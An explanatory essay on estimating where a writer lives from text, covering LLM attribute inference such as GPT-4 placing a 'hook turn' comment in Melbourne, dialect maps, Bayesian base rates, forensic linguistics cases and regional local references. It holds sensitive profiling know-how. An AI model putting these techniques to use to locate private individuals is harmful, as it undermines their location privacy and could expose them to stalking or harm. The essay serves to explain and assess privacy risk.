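# Inferring Where a Writer Lives from Dialect, Local References and Regional Foods, and What It Means for Location Privacy

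## What it means to locate a writer from text

Text geolocation means estimating a writer's location from what they wrote, without data from their device. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a study from ETH Zurich, gives the example of a comment on an online forum post about daily commutes. The writer complains about a nasty intersection and adds, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". OpenAI's model GPT-4 identified the city as Melbourne because drivers there in particular make hook turns. The researchers made up the comment to protect real people, but kept it close to posts they had found on Reddit.

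The writer disclosed that they travel to work, regularly pass the same junction, and know a manoeuvre as a "hook turn", but named no city, country, street or landmark. Australians drive on the left, so a right turn normally starts from the middle of the road. In a hook turn, the driver pulls over to the left, waits for the lights to change for the cross street, and then turns right across all the lanes. Central Melbourne requires hook turns at some junctions so that turning cars do not block the trams. Few other places require them of motorists. The name is also a hint, since "hook turn" is the Australian term and British writers say "two-stage turn".

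The phrase is a cue, meaning a feature of a text that is more common among writers from some places than from others. It doesn't prove where the writer lives, because Australian cyclists are allowed to make hook turns at most intersections, and someone who cycles to work in Brisbane could have written the same sentence. Most cues are weaker than this one, and many seem insignificant to the person who types them.

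GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training gives it broad knowledge of the world, including traffic rules, which it can use to answer questions about new text. It needs neither special training for the task nor a stored record of the writer. In *Position*, a paper on privacy risks, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) call this "indirect attribute inference" and distinguish it from the better-known risk that a model will repeat personal data from its training set. Deleting everything about the commuter from the training data would not have prevented the inference, because the evidence was in the comment itself.

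### Text compared with device data

Most advice on location privacy concerns signals from a device, and the user has some control over nearly all of them. One such signal is a geotag, a set of coordinates that a phone or platform attaches to a post. X (formerly Twitter) leaves this feature off until a user opts in, and the user can later turn it off and delete the location data from past posts, according to X's *Post location FAQs*. Few people opt in. *You Are Where You Tweet*, by Cheng, Caverlee and Lee, found geotags on fewer than 0.42% of the posts it sampled from Twitter in 2009 and 2010. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, still found them on under 1% of its sample of 2025 posts from X.

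An IP address is harder to withhold, because a website needs it to send anything back. Commercial databases translate these addresses into places. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) checked four of these databases against 37,302 observations with known locations in 175 countries. The median error was between 3 and 16 km on fixed connections, depending on the database, and between 179 and 207 km on mobile networks, where one block of addresses often serves customers spread over a wide area. Each database got the country wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. A user can mask the address with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server somewhere else.

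Phones also reveal their position to the mobile network through the masts they connect to. Apple's *Limit precise location from mobile networks* describes a setting, available on a few recent models and with certain carriers, that can make the location data available to the network less precise, showing a neighbourhood rather than a street address.

These controls are incomplete. In November 2025, X began rolling out a feature that shows the country where an account is based. Users can display a wider region instead, but Human Rights Watch, in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), found no apparent way to hide the location entirely. It also noted that X was working on a warning for accounts that connect through a VPN. Fortune (2025) reported that a VPN could still mask the true location, though some accounts carried a notice that their location might be wrong.

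Still, a setting or tool can at least weaken each of these signals, and text has no equivalent. Even if the commuter had refused geotags, used a VPN and left the profile blank, anyone could still read the reference to the hook turn years later, without access to network data. Cheng and colleagues considered it an advantage that their method used only the words of tweets and so didn't need IP addresses or private login information. This also makes it harder for writers to keep their location private. They can leave out a cue or plant a false one, but only if they recognize it as a cue.

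### Residence, origin, visit and topic

Even a strong cue may point to a place where the writer does not live, as small changes to the commuter's sentence show. "My dad taught me to do hook turns" suggests where the writer grew up. "Our taxi from the airport sat waiting for a hook turn" suggests a visit. "Why do they still have hook turns in Melbourne?" is about Melbourne, but if anything it suggests that the writer lives elsewhere. The original sentence combines "hook turn" with "commute", which makes residence by far the most likely reading.

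Researchers classify a writer's locations in different ways. *A Survey of Location Prediction on Twitter* (Zheng, Han and Sun, 2017) distinguishes a user's home location (the long-term address), the tweet location (where the user was when posting) and the mentioned location (a place named in the text). It has no category for where the user is originally from. Staab and colleagues had their human labellers record current residence and place of birth separately. Place of birth is closer to origin, although people often grow up elsewhere.

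The most common source of confusion is probably that people write about places where they don't live. Cheng and colleagues give the example of New Yorkers who post about basketball games in Los Angeles or an earthquake in Haiti. A method that only counted place names would locate these people in Los Angeles or Haiti. Travel causes similar errors, since two weeks of holiday posts can outnumber the posts from home.

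Residence and origin are harder to separate because the same text may contain evidence of both. One of the invented users in the ETH Zurich study is a software engineer born in Cleveland, Ohio, and living in Zurich. His description of the fondue at the local Christmas market is evidence that he lives in Zurich. A turn of phrase kept from childhood would be evidence that he comes from Ohio, which would not contradict the evidence about Zurich.

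Another invented example from the same study is labelled with Athens as the writer's location, but the evidence is less clear. The writer recalls being baptised, "which is done here in quite some fashion", and then being pushed around some ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum. The word "here" only indicates that the writer is in Greece today, and the ruins indicate that they were in Athens as a baby. Athens may well be the best guess for where they live now, but it assumes that they never moved.

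Which of these places matters depends on who is asking. A linguist mapping dialects wants to know where people grew up, and an emergency service wants to know where they are now. Someone who wants to harm a writer usually wants to know where the writer lives.

### How precise a guess is, and how researchers score it

A location can be given as a country, region, city, neighbourhood or address, and a single text can hold cues at several of these levels. In another example by Staab and colleagues, a commuter in Canada's "western capital" mentions Stanley Park, a discounted ticket, and a wait until 6:30 before crossing from fare zone 2 to fare zone 3. The park is enough to identify Vancouver. The fare boundary narrows the journey to particular parts of the transit network, but not nearly enough to identify an address.

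A guess can therefore be correct at one level, such as the state, without specifying the next, such as the city. If the true answer is Cleveland, "Ohio" is a better guess than "Berlin", and Staab and colleagues classify answers like "Ohio" as "less precise" rather than wrong. Other researchers avoid the problem by converting locations to coordinates and measuring the distance between the guess and the true location. Three measures are common in this literature.

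- **Top-k accuracy** is the share of cases in which the right answer is among the first k guesses. Top-1 accuracy allows one guess and top-3 accuracy allows three, so the second figure can never be lower than the first.
- **Median error distance** is the distance between guessed and true location that half of the guesses beat.
- **Accuracy within 161 km**, or 100 miles, is the share of guesses that land no further than that from the true location.

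Suppose a system guesses the homes of five writers and misses by 2, 10, 40, 300 and 6,000 km. The median error is 40 km, and accuracy within 161 km is 60%, or three of the five guesses. The mean error is about 1,270 km, almost entirely because one guess landed on the wrong continent. Zheng and colleagues note that the median is less sensitive to such wild misses. That makes it a fair summary of the typical case, but a system with a good median can still be wildly wrong about a large minority of writers.

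The 161 km limit is generous. A circle of that radius covers about 81,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Austria, and a guess of "Melbourne" would count as correct for somebody in Ballarat, a separate city about 100 km away. Cheng and colleagues were using the limit in 2010, and it is still used. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) applies it to placing locations named in crisis documents. Work on photographs tends to be stricter. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) scored guesses from 300 images at 25 km for the city and 1 km for the street, and the best model came within 1 km in 49% of cases. Comparing percentages from different studies means little unless they use the same distance limit.

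Two further details can change a system's score even when the quality of its guesses stays the same: what counts as a hit among k guesses, and whether the system may skip some writers. Zheng and colleagues count a hit only when one of the guesses exactly matches the right place, whereas Cheng and colleagues accept any guessed city within 100 miles of the writer's true location. A system that guesses only when the evidence is good can have high precision (the share of its guesses that are correct) but low recall (the share of all writers it places correctly).

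### Base rates and the weight of one cue

How far should a single cue move a guess? That depends partly on the base rate, the share of possible writers who live in a place before anyone considers the cue. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which people from the place use the cue, divided by the rate at which everybody else does.

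Suppose 1 in 1,000 writers on a forum lives in a certain town, and 20% of the town's residents use a phrase that 0.1% of other people use. The likelihood ratio is 20 divided by 0.1, or 200, which makes the phrase a very strong cue. When a writer uses it, the odds that they live in the town rise from 1:999 to 200:999. The probability rises from 0.1% to 200/(200 + 999), or about 17%, so the writer still probably lives somewhere else.

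The result is less surprising when you count people. If the forum has 100,000 writers, 100 of them live in the town and 20 of those use the phrase. Of the 99,900 others, 0.1% use it, or about 100 people. So roughly 120 writers use the phrase, and only 20 of them live in the town. Outsiders rarely use it, but there are so many of them that they make up most of the people who do.

The probability is sensitive to both the town's share of the forum's writers and the rate at which outsiders use the phrase. If the town held 1 in 100 of the writers, the same phrase would raise the probability to about 67%. If the town's share stayed small and 1% of outsiders used the phrase, the likelihood ratio would drop to 20 and the probability to about 2%. Because 80% of residents never use the phrase, its absence lowers the odds on the town by only a fifth.

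Cheng and colleagues found that use of the word "rockets" in their sample peaked sharply around Houston, home to a NASA centre and a basketball team called the Rockets. But they warned that one word reveals very little about where its author is, because people in other cities use it too.

The base rate for a town changes with whatever else the guesser knows. Some of Reddit's forums, called subreddits, are devoted to a single city, and a guesser can give high odds that a comment in Houston's subreddit comes from someone in Houston before reading it. The human labellers in the ETH Zurich study could see which subreddit each comment came from, and without that information they could not have worked out 51 of the personal details.

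The same arithmetic explains why Melbourne was a sensible guess for the hook-turn comment. About one Australian in five lives there, so for a writer who is probably Australian the odds start near 1:4. Suppose, for illustration, that people in Melbourne are ten times as likely as other Australians to complain about a hook turn on the way to work. The odds then become 10:4, a probability of about 71%. The guesser ends up much more confident than with the small town's phrase, even though that phrase was a cue twenty times as strong.

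## Dialect words, spelling and grammar, and how linguists read them

The small town's phrase in the last calculation was invented, but some real words are much like it. Americans have no shared name for the strip of grass between the sidewalk and the street. In the Upper Midwest it is a "boulevard", in South Florida a "swale" and in north-eastern Ohio a "devil strip", according to 99% Invisible's *On Verges*. Each is a regional variant, meaning one of several words, spellings or constructions for the same thing, used mainly in one area. Linguists use such variants to infer an unknown writer's region, which they call geolinguistic profiling.

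### Why regional variants arise and last

Some variants came with the people who settled a place. Ohio State University's *Ohio Speaks* traces the state's dialect boundaries to the routes European settlers took west. A map of Ohioans' vowel pronunciations today looks a lot like a map of their predecessors' barn-building styles.

Others arise when something new needs a name and people in different cities choose different ones. In the days of streetcars, people called the gap between two parallel tracks the "devil strip" because passing cars could crush anyone caught there, according to *Devil Strip*, from the language radio programme A Way with Words. The hosts say that people in Rochester, Buffalo, Toronto, Montreal and Ottawa once used the term for the grass strip too, but that it now survives almost only in Akron, Ohio. In *Berm*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Clements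 suggests that the term came instead from "devil's lane", a no man's land between the fences of neighbouring farms.

Whatever its origin, such a word can stay local because people seldom discuss the grass strip with anyone outside their own town, and no shop sells it under a national brand name. But even words for common things still differ between regions. Boing Boing (2013) reports that sociolinguists no longer think, as the linguist Bert Vaux was taught when he was a doctoral student, that mass media has largely erased American dialects. Children learn to talk mainly from family and friends, and many people keep their local speech because it shows where they belong.

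New variants also keep appearing. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) reviews a study that mapped 2,603 words across the 200 largest metropolitan areas in the United States and found the newest ones concentrated in densely populated cities. This fits linguists' gravity model, in which words spread more easily between places that are larger and closer together. A new slang word can therefore spread from one big city to another without reaching the towns in between, so for a while it is a better clue to the size of a writer's city than to its region.

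### How they reach writing

Dialects can differ in sound, grammar and vocabulary. Ordinary spelling hides most differences in sound, and differences in vocabulary are the easiest to see. A car is a *coche* in Spain, an *auto* in Argentina and a *carro* in Colombia. A bread roll is a *Brötchen* in much of northern Germany, a *Schrippe* in Berlin and a *Semmel* in Bavaria and Austria. French speakers in Belgium and Switzerland say *septante* for seventy, where people in France say *soixante-dix*. For eighty, Belgians say *quatre-vingts*, as the French do, but people in the Swiss canton of Vaud say *huitante*. Writing out someone's age in words may therefore reveal the writer's country, or even their canton.

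The same word can be regional in one text and ordinary in another. In parts of the American South, "Coke" can mean any fizzy drink, which people elsewhere call "soda" or "pop", but it can also mean Coca-Cola, as it does everywhere. *Crowdsourcing Dialect Characterization through Twitter* (2014) gives the many double meanings of this kind as a reason for studying Spanish rather than English. A human reader can usually tell from the sentence which meaning the writer intended.

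Spelling mostly shows which country someone went to school in. "Colour" makes an American unlikely, and "colour" together with "tire" and "curb" suggests a Canadian, since a British writer would use "tyre" and "kerb". Swiss writers of standard German use "ss" where Germans and Austrians use "ß", so a street is a *Strasse* in Zurich and a *Straße* in Vienna. These cues are easy to check but coarse, and a spellchecker set to American English will prompt a writer in Leeds to use "color".

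People tend to notice grammar less than vocabulary. "The car needs washed" is normal in western Pennsylvania, much of Ohio, Scotland and Northern Ireland. In Irish English, "I'm after eating" means "I have just eaten". *Vos tenés* ("you have") is the everyday form in Argentina, Uruguay and much of Central America, while somebody from Madrid or Mexico City would write *tú tienes*.

Some writers spell words as they pronounce them. "Cannae" and "didnae" suggest Scotland. Swiss German has no official spelling, so people who text in it spell words roughly as they say them. Roemling (2024), in *Digital Methodologies in Forensic Linguistic Authorship Analysis*, shows a post that contains "auso" and "sobauds", where standard German has *also* and *sobald*. The "u" in place of "l" reflects a pronunciation typical of the area around Bern, which narrows the guess from Switzerland to one part of it.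 *Combining Deep Learning and String Kernels* (2020) describes software that uses this kind of evidence to estimate where Swiss German tweets come from.

Finally, people mix languages. In Singapore and Malaysia, an English sentence may end in "lah". New Zealanders writing in English use the Māori word "whānau" for an extended family. Such mixing is often better evidence of a writer's community than of their location. Tagalog mixed with English suggests the Philippines, but it could equally come from one of the many cities abroad where Filipinos live and work.

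*Dialectometric analysis of language variation in Twitter* (2017) describes dialect boundaries as always diffuse, with speech changing gradually from one place to the next. A variant makes it more likely that a writer lives in some places than in others, but it rarely rules a place out.

### How linguists connect a word to an area

A linguist needs to know who else uses a variant before treating it as evidence. The classic source for American English is the Dictionary of American Regional English (DARE). Between 1965 and 1970 its chief editor, Frederic Cassidy, sent 80 fieldworkers to 1,002 communities, where they surveyed 2,777 people using a questionnaire of more than 1,600 questions. The questions covered topics including weather, furniture, foods, insects and courtship. The editors plotted the answers on maps adjusted for population, so that a word would not look common in a state just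 because many people live there.

The fieldworkers looked for people who had lived in the same community all their lives. They also favoured older people, because Cassidy wanted to record words that were dying out. According to the Dictionary of American Regional English's *History of DARE*, 66% of informants were 60 or older, and only about 10% were under 40. This was a sensible way to make a dictionary, but it affects what a profiler can do with it. The informants' home town and current town were the same, so the maps cannot distinguish between the two. The maps are also dated. Somebody who was 65 in 1967 learned to talk before the First World War, and the last volume of the main alphabet did not appear until 2012. According to the Harvard Gazette (2013), researchers planned to survey the Wisconsin communities again to see what had changed in nearly 50 years.

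Vaux and Scott Golder used a faster method for the Harvard Dialect Survey, begun in 2002. They collected answers to 122 questions from more than 50,000 people and showed them as coloured points on a map. Josh Katz, then a graduate student in statistics, turned the points into continuous maps by estimating usage at each spot from the nearest respondents. He then ran his own survey. Knight Lab's *Behind the dialect map interactive* (2014) describes how he used more than 350,000 responses to find the questions that best separated one region from another. He dropped "Pancakes or flapjacks?" because nearly everyone says pancakes. An answer that is equally common everywhere has a likelihood ratio of 1 (see the previous section), so it doesn't help infer where someone lives.

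The outcome was a quiz that the New York Times published in December 2013. It asks 25 questions, colours a map of the United States, and names the three cities, out of 150, whose residents are most likely to answer as the user did. According to the newspaper's explanation, reproduced in Language Log's *Interactive dialect map*, the colour shows the chance that a random person in a place would answer a random question the same way as the user. This is the probability of the answers given the place, but locating a writer requires the probability of the place given the answers, which also depends on the base rate. A village and a city with identical speech get the same colour on the quiz map, even though the writer is far more likely to come from the city.

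The linguist who wrote the Language Log post also noticed a lot of red and orange across the South on his own map, even though he had answered in the quiz that he didn't say "y'all". He suspected either the method of combining answers or the answers themselves, since the quiz relies on people's own reports of how they speak, and some Southerners may regard "y'all" as non-standard and not admit to using it.

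Geotagged posts avoid this problem, because researchers can count what people actually write. They take one concept, such as "car", list the competing words for it, and calculate each word's share of the total in each place. *Learning about Spanish dialects through Twitter* (2015) did this for tens of concepts across the Spanish-speaking world. Traditional surveys typically relied on a few hundred informants, and newspapers, the other large source of text, keep to standard usage. For German, *Tracing Identity through Language* (2024) uses 21 million posts from Jodel, an app that connects people within 10 to 15 km of each other, and fills in the places with no data using a statistical method called kriging.

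Dialect maps made from tweets mostly agree with the older survey maps. One study covered in *Language, Place, and Social Media* compared 36 sets of British words, including "mate", "pal" and "buddy", and found that tweets broadly matched traditional survey data. Another found between three and eight dialect areas in the United States; the number depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the map. A geotag records where somebody was when they posted, so a student from Texas who tweets from Boston counts as a Bostonian, whereas Cassidy's fieldworkers would not have interviewed that student.

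### The ransom note and the closed list

The best-known example of what an expert can do with one good word comes from Roger Shuy, an emeritus professor of linguistics at Georgetown University. His 2001 essay *Crime Solvers' Tool Kit* describes a ransom note left on the doorstep of a kidnapped girl's parents. The writer demanded $10,000 in a diaper bag and told them to "Put it in the green trash kan on the devil strip" at a street corner.

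Shuy noticed that the writer had misspelled "can", "cops" and "daughter" ("kan", "kops", "dautter") but had spelled "precious", "diaper" and "watching" correctly and punctuated competently. People with little schooling don't usually make that pattern of errors, so he concluded that an educated writer was pretending to be uneducated. He also noticed the term "devil strip", which, according to DARE, was used in and around Akron. The police had only one well-educated man from Akron on their list of suspects, and he confessed when they confronted him with these clues.

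Sources disagree about the word's exact territory more than the story suggests. Shuy thought that somebody from Cleveland, less than an hour's drive from Akron, would probably not know the term, and Clements says the same of people from Cleveland and Canton. But Bob on Books' *Growing Up in Working Class Youngstown* (2023) describes growing up with it in Youngstown, some 50 miles east of Akron, and cites a Harvard blog that extends its range to Cleveland. If the list had included an educated man from Youngstown, the phrase might not have distinguished him from the man from Akron.

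What made the phrase so useful was the list. On the forum in the earlier example, a phrase with a likelihood ratio of 200 left only about a 17% chance that the writer came from the small town. Now suppose there are ten suspects, all equally likely at first, and one of them is from the town. The odds on that suspect start at 1:9:

1:9 × 200 = 200:9

That is a probability of 200/209, or about 96%. It is higher than on the forum because there are nine outsiders for every resident here, compared with 999 there. The phrase is equally strong evidence in both cases.

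The figure depends on who else is on the list. If two of the ten suspects come from the town, the figure for each is about 49%. If all ten do, the phrase cannot help distinguish them, so a local word is most useful when the crime was committed far from where people use it.

The probability that the suspect is the writer also depends on whether the writer is on the list. Suppose the police think there is a 50% chance that the list includes the writer, and that otherwise the writer could be anyone from a population in which 1 person in 1,000 lives in the town. The suspect's probability then falls to about 90%. If the crime took place in the town, a writer who wasn't on the list would probably be a local too, and the suspect's probability would fall to about 9%.

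A method that chooses from a fixed list of places gives a best match even when the right place isn't on the list. The dialect quiz offered only American cities, so it matched foreigners to those too. Two Australians commenting on Language Log both got New York and nearby Yonkers and Jersey City as their three cities. Another commenter suggested that cities with more immigrants from Commonwealth countries might have a few more people who talk like Australians, a small difference that would be enough to put New York at the top.

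### Two weak words

In Shuy's second case, the police had a note signed "Sons of Gestapo", found near the site of what he calls a train bombing in south-east Nevada. They already had several suspects when they asked him for a profile. He looked at two words, "awoke" and "kerosene", and the Northeast was the only region that fit both. The note said "the women awoke to say their morning prayers", and DARE's summary of earlier surveys listed "awoke" as common in New York State, rare in the North Midland (roughly a band running west from Pennsylvania) and absent further south. DARE's informants used "kerosene" more in the Southeast and Northeast, while "coal oil" was the usual term in Pennsylvania and the Midlands.

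This is much weaker evidence than "devil strip". The surveys recorded which form people used in speech, and "awoke" is ordinary in formal writing anywhere in the country, so someone composing a political indictment might well choose it over "woke up". Suppose, generously, that "awoke" is twice as common among Northeasterners as among other Americans and "kerosene" one and a half times as common. If the two words vary independently, their combined likelihood ratio is 3. With ten suspects, one of them from the Northeast, the odds that the Northeasterner is the writer rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25% probability, so the writer is still probably one of the other nine.

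Shuy also judged the writer to be Catholic, well educated, white and male. He inferred that the writer was male partly because the note lacked hedging and phrases like "so happy" that he associated with women. Only one suspect was an educated, white, Catholic man who had grown up in the Northeast. Shuy writes that conclusions from so little evidence "must always be offered tentatively" and that the clues "certainly did not identify the train bomber", but he reports that the man confessed when an investigator confronted him with the language evidence.

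That ending seems inconsistent with the public record. The Los Angeles Times' *Note From Train Wreck Site Assails Police Agencies* describes a note signed "Sons of the Gestapo" at the site of a fatal Amtrak derailment near Hyder, Arizona, in October 1995. The note's text, as printed in Unresolved's *Sunset Limited Derailment*, contains the sentences about "awoke" and "kerosene" that Shuy quotes, so this is evidently the same note. Yet 25 years after the derailment, the Associated Press (2020) reported that the FBI and others were still offering up to $310,000 for information leading to an arrest and conviction.

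According to a closing note in Shuy's essay, some names and places in the cases were changed for confidentiality. That could explain why Arizona became Nevada, but not a confession followed by a reward. The ransom case is also difficult to check, because its names and places may have been changed and Shuy gives no date or state for it. Retellings differ too. Hector and Curzan, in *TWTS*, put it in Illinois in the 1970s, while ArtsJournal's *Onward To Z, Y’all! Dictionary Of American Regional English Almost Complete* (2010) puts it in the 1990s. The reasoning about "devil strip" is sound either way, but the case is better as an illustration of the method than as proof that it works.

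### The Unabomber's spelling

The third case is far better documented. Between 1978 and 1995 Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whom the FBI knew only as the Unabomber, sent or planted bombs that killed three people. The FBI asked several people, including Shuy, to study his letters and, later, his 35,000-word manifesto.

In one letter the bomber wrote of going out "in the sierras" to relax. Shuy thought that calling mountains in general "sierras" was a habit from northern California, where the Sierra Nevada is. But the bomber used no other landscape words from the American West, such as "mesa", "gulch" or "butte", so Shuy suspected that the bomber had lived there for only part of his life.

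Shuy connected the bomber's spellings, such as "clew" for "clue" and "wilfully" for "willfully", with the Chicago Tribune, whose publisher, Robert McCormick, had imposed simplified spellings on the paper. Shuy guessed that the writer had grown up reading it in the 1940s and 1950s, which would make him about 50. Kaczynski was born in Chicago in 1942 and grew up in the area.

The inference was good, though the individual spellings are less distinctive than they look. "Wilfully" is standard in Britain, and so is "analyse", which an FBI agent singles out among the bomber's spellings in HSToday's *How the Unabomber's Writings Helped Lead Investigators to His Door*. Alone, those two words suggest an Englishman. The Taranaki Daily News' *Simpler Spelling* (1934) gave "skilful" as an example of the Tribune's first 24 reforms, but its New Zealand readers would already have been spelling the word that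 way. "Clew", which the Columbia Journalism Review lists among McCormick's decrees, is stronger evidence.

The date is also less precise. Shuy says that the system "soon faded", but according to Time it began in January 1934 and was only starting to shrink when McCormick died in 1955. American Heritage's *1975 Twenty-five Years Ago* dates its end to September 1975. A much younger reader, or one elsewhere in the Midwest, could have picked up some of the same spellings. Midwestern schoolteachers, according to Time, struggled to keep them out of their pupils' work.

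Shuy is clear that Kaczynski was caught because his brother, David, recognised the ideas and style of the published manifesto, not because of the profile. A lawyer for David gave the FBI an essay that Kaczynski had written in 1971. James Fitzgerald of the FBI then compared the manifesto with Kaczynski's known writings, and a judge found the similarities strong enough to justify a search warrant. Testing whether one person wrote both required a suspect, which the regional profile had not supplied.

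For all three cases, Shuy claims only that profiling narrows the list of suspects for investigators to follow up. He cites an estimate that about 99% of American English is much the same for everybody, which leaves the profiler about 1% to work with.

### Disguise and the expert's expectations

Writers can disguise only the features they are aware of. The kidnapper faked his spelling but left "devil strip" alone, probably because people know that spelling reflects education, while few know which of their everyday words are local. In Bob on Books, the writer recalls assuming that "devil strip" was universal until he used it with a neighbour in central Ohio, who looked puzzled and then said, "Oh, you mean the tree lawn."

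Carlson's master's thesis, *Linguistic Hide-n-Seek* (2023), examines 14 texts from 11 criminal cases. It distinguishes writers who try to sound like nobody in particular, writers who imitate a specific person, and writers who only want to sound unlike themselves. Richard Illes, a doctor who killed his wife in Pennsylvania in 1999, was in the third group. He wrote his lawyer an anonymous letter saying that Illes was innocent. It was full of mistakes and even misspelled his name. He also wrote a second letter, with far fewer errors, in which he boasted that the first had fooled the police into thinking its author was unintelligent.

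Imitation tends to fail in a similar way. After Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, he sent emails in her name. According to an article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, he knew she used a lot of semicolons, so he used even more than she did, but he put them in the grammatical positions where he normally used them himself.

Regional words are easier to fake than a pattern of semicolon use, because a writer needs only one. Anyone who has read about the "devil strip" ransom note could now use the phrase in a letter to implicate someone from Akron. A profiler should therefore be suspicious of a single conspicuous regional word, and more confident when several unremarkable ones point to the same region.

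Experts can also introduce errors themselves. Someone who knows that a suspect comes from the Northeast can search a note for north-eastern words and will probably find some, since most texts contain a few words that are slightly more common in any given region. It is easy to overlook the words that are more common elsewhere. In the Unabomber case, Fitzgerald told KPBS (2017) that the first four bombs had been left in or posted from Chicago. It was reasonable to suspect Chicago on that basis, and legitimate to combine this with the linguistic evidence. But the match with the Tribune was not a blind prediction, because there was already reason to suspect Chicago.

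The New Yorker describes two cases in which this kind of analysis went wrong. Donald Foster, an English professor who had correctly named the anonymous author of the novel *Primary Colors*, later implicated the scientist Steven Hatfill in the anthrax attacks of 2001. Hatfill was innocent, and the accusation wrecked his career. In the other case, prosecutors tied a prisoner to a note about a killing partly through odd spellings such as "has'nt". The linguist Robert Leonard found that members of the man's gang copied out propaganda by hand as a punishment and had all picked up the same oddities, so the spellings identified the gang rather than one man.

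In Shuy's first two cases, the police used the linguistic evidence to obtain the confessions that then seemed to confirm it, so the confessions are not an independent check. A better test would be for the linguist to write down a region, and how confident they are in it, before learning anything about the suspects. In The New Yorker's version of the kidnapping, Shuy did roughly that when he asked whether one of the suspects was an educated man born in Akron, and the police were stunned. Shuy's own essay doesn't describe the exchange.

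Leonard sets out competing hypotheses about who wrote a text and presents the evidence for each. Roemling's maps offer another safeguard, since anyone can look up a word and see where people use it without trusting an analyst's memory. But *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics* (2024), which trains classifiers on German posts, notes that profiling is often still done manually and relies on the expert. Shuy's essay describes three profiles that seemed to fit in the end, but without a count of the profiles that didn't, they cannot show how often an expert gets the region right.

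### Why dialect marks upbringing more than address

Even a correct dialect profile may not show where a writer lives now, because people acquire most of their everyday vocabulary and grammar as children, and moving doesn't erase it. Katz told Knight Lab that his quiz wasn't designed to show where people grew up, and that for many people it would show where their parents grew up. Discover's *What is your American dialect?* describes how its writer, who had spent most of his life on the West Coast, got a map that still reflected his few childhood years in upstate New York, though he thought he had lost the words he learned there.

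People's dialects do change when they move, however. Vaux noticed his Harvard students' speech changing gradually after they arrived, according to WNYC's *The Man Behind The Dialect Quiz*. A commenter on Language Log who had left the Delaware Valley stopped calling a long filled sandwich a "hoagie" because they expected nobody to understand, and the quiz identified their present home. Another commenter took the quiz twice. It placed them near San Francisco, where they had lived as a teenager and young adult, when they answered with the words they used as an adult. When they used the words they remembered from childhood, the results were Little Rock, Jackson and Baton Rouge. They had spent very little time in the South, but both parents came from there.

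Newcomers probably first change the words that cause confusion, and learn new ones for things they had no name for. Clements grew up in Virginia and North Carolina with no word for the grass strip, moved to Akron in 1971 and immediately heard "devil's strip". If he took up the term, it would correctly show where he lived but wrongly suggest that he grew up there. The writer of Bob on Books carried the same term from Youngstown to central Ohio, so it would correctly suggest where that writer was from but be misleading about where the writer lived after the move.

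Kaczynski's texts show how large the gap can be between the places reflected in a writer's language and the place where he lives. Shuy identified the city where Kaczynski grew up from the spelling, and "sierras" fits the two years he taught at Berkeley in the late 1960s. But by the time the manifesto appeared, Kaczynski had lived in Montana for more than two decades, and nothing in Shuy's profile suggested that. The absence of words like "gulch" and "butte" was even evidence against a long stay in the West.

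## Regional foods, landmarks and other local references

A local reference is a mention of something tied to a place, such as a dish, shop, fare, road, school system or event. Kaczynski's spelling could not reveal that he lived in Montana, but a complaint about the road into Lincoln, the town nearest his cabin, might have.

A dialect word is a local name for an ordinary thing, while a local reference mentions a thing that is itself local. Indians call the same crisp, water-filled snack *golgappa* in Delhi, *pani puri* in Mumbai and *puchka* in Kolkata, so the name is a matter of dialect. Few takeaways outside the Middlesbrough area in north-east England sell the parmo, a breaded cutlet under white sauce and melted cheese, so a writer who mentions picking one up on the way home is making a local reference. Some phrases, such as "the 405", combine the two. Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle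 each have a highway with that number, but mainly Southern Californians put "the" before it.

A guesser can interpret a local reference by finding out where the thing is, which often takes only a few seconds with a web search. Interpreting a dialect word requires knowing who uses it, and DARE's fieldworkers needed five years of interviews to find that out. Translation and spellchecking also remove a lot of dialect, but translating a text into French leaves the name of a local food such as the parmo unchanged.

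Local references are also better evidence than dialect of where someone lives now. A person who moves from Middlesbrough to London keeps many of the words they grew up with, but soon stops mentioning Middlesbrough's buses. Some local references don't point to the writer's current home, and the same is true of place names, which *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) warns may be origins, destinations or points of comparison.

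### Shops, roads, schools, weather and sport

In *American cultural regions mapped through the lexical analysis of social media*, Louf, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) measured how topics vary across the United States. They took 3.3 billion geotagged tweets from 2015 to 2021, counted how often the 10,000 most common words appeared in each county (leaving out words like "the" and "um"), and grouped counties with similar patterns of use. This gave five regions. In the region centred on Texas and Oklahoma, the most characteristic word was "Whataburger", the name of a fast-food chain from Texas, followed by "Texas".

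Naming a chain points to the area where it has branches. Whataburger now has restaurants in more than a dozen states, so naming it is weaker evidence that a writer lives in Texas than it used to be. Naming an independent corner shop narrows the location to a neighbourhood. Prices narrow the area too, even without a currency sign, since a coffee that costs 450 is more likely to be in Tokyo than in Berlin. They can also date a text. New York's subway fare was $2.90 only from August 2023 until the start of 2026.

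A named junction is one of the most precise local references, but it marks a point on the writer's route, not their home. Names like "Station Road" also occur in hundreds of towns. A bus number or fare zone covers a larger area. General complaints about traffic are much weaker evidence. Louf and colleagues found that the word "traffic" was characteristic of big cities on both coasts, so it suggests that the writer lives in a big city, but not which one.

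References to schools and public offices usually narrow a writer's location only to a state or country. An American who mentions going to the RMV probably lives in Massachusetts, because most other states call the same office the DMV. Exams are less reliable clues to where someone lives now, because adults also mention the ones they took in school. "My daughter has her Regents next week" suggests that the writer lives in New York State now, while "I failed my Regents" only suggests that they went to school there.

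Mentions of the weather help locate a writer mainly when the post has a date. A hailstorm may hit only a few suburbs, while a heatwave may cover half a continent. "It's snowing" on its own rules out very little, but someone who mentions the weather twenty times in a winter gives a guesser twenty reports to check against weather records, and few towns will match all of them. The same goes for power cuts, street festivals and roadworks. Large events are worse evidence than small ones because people everywhere discuss them. New Yorkers, for example, posted about the earthquake in Haiti.

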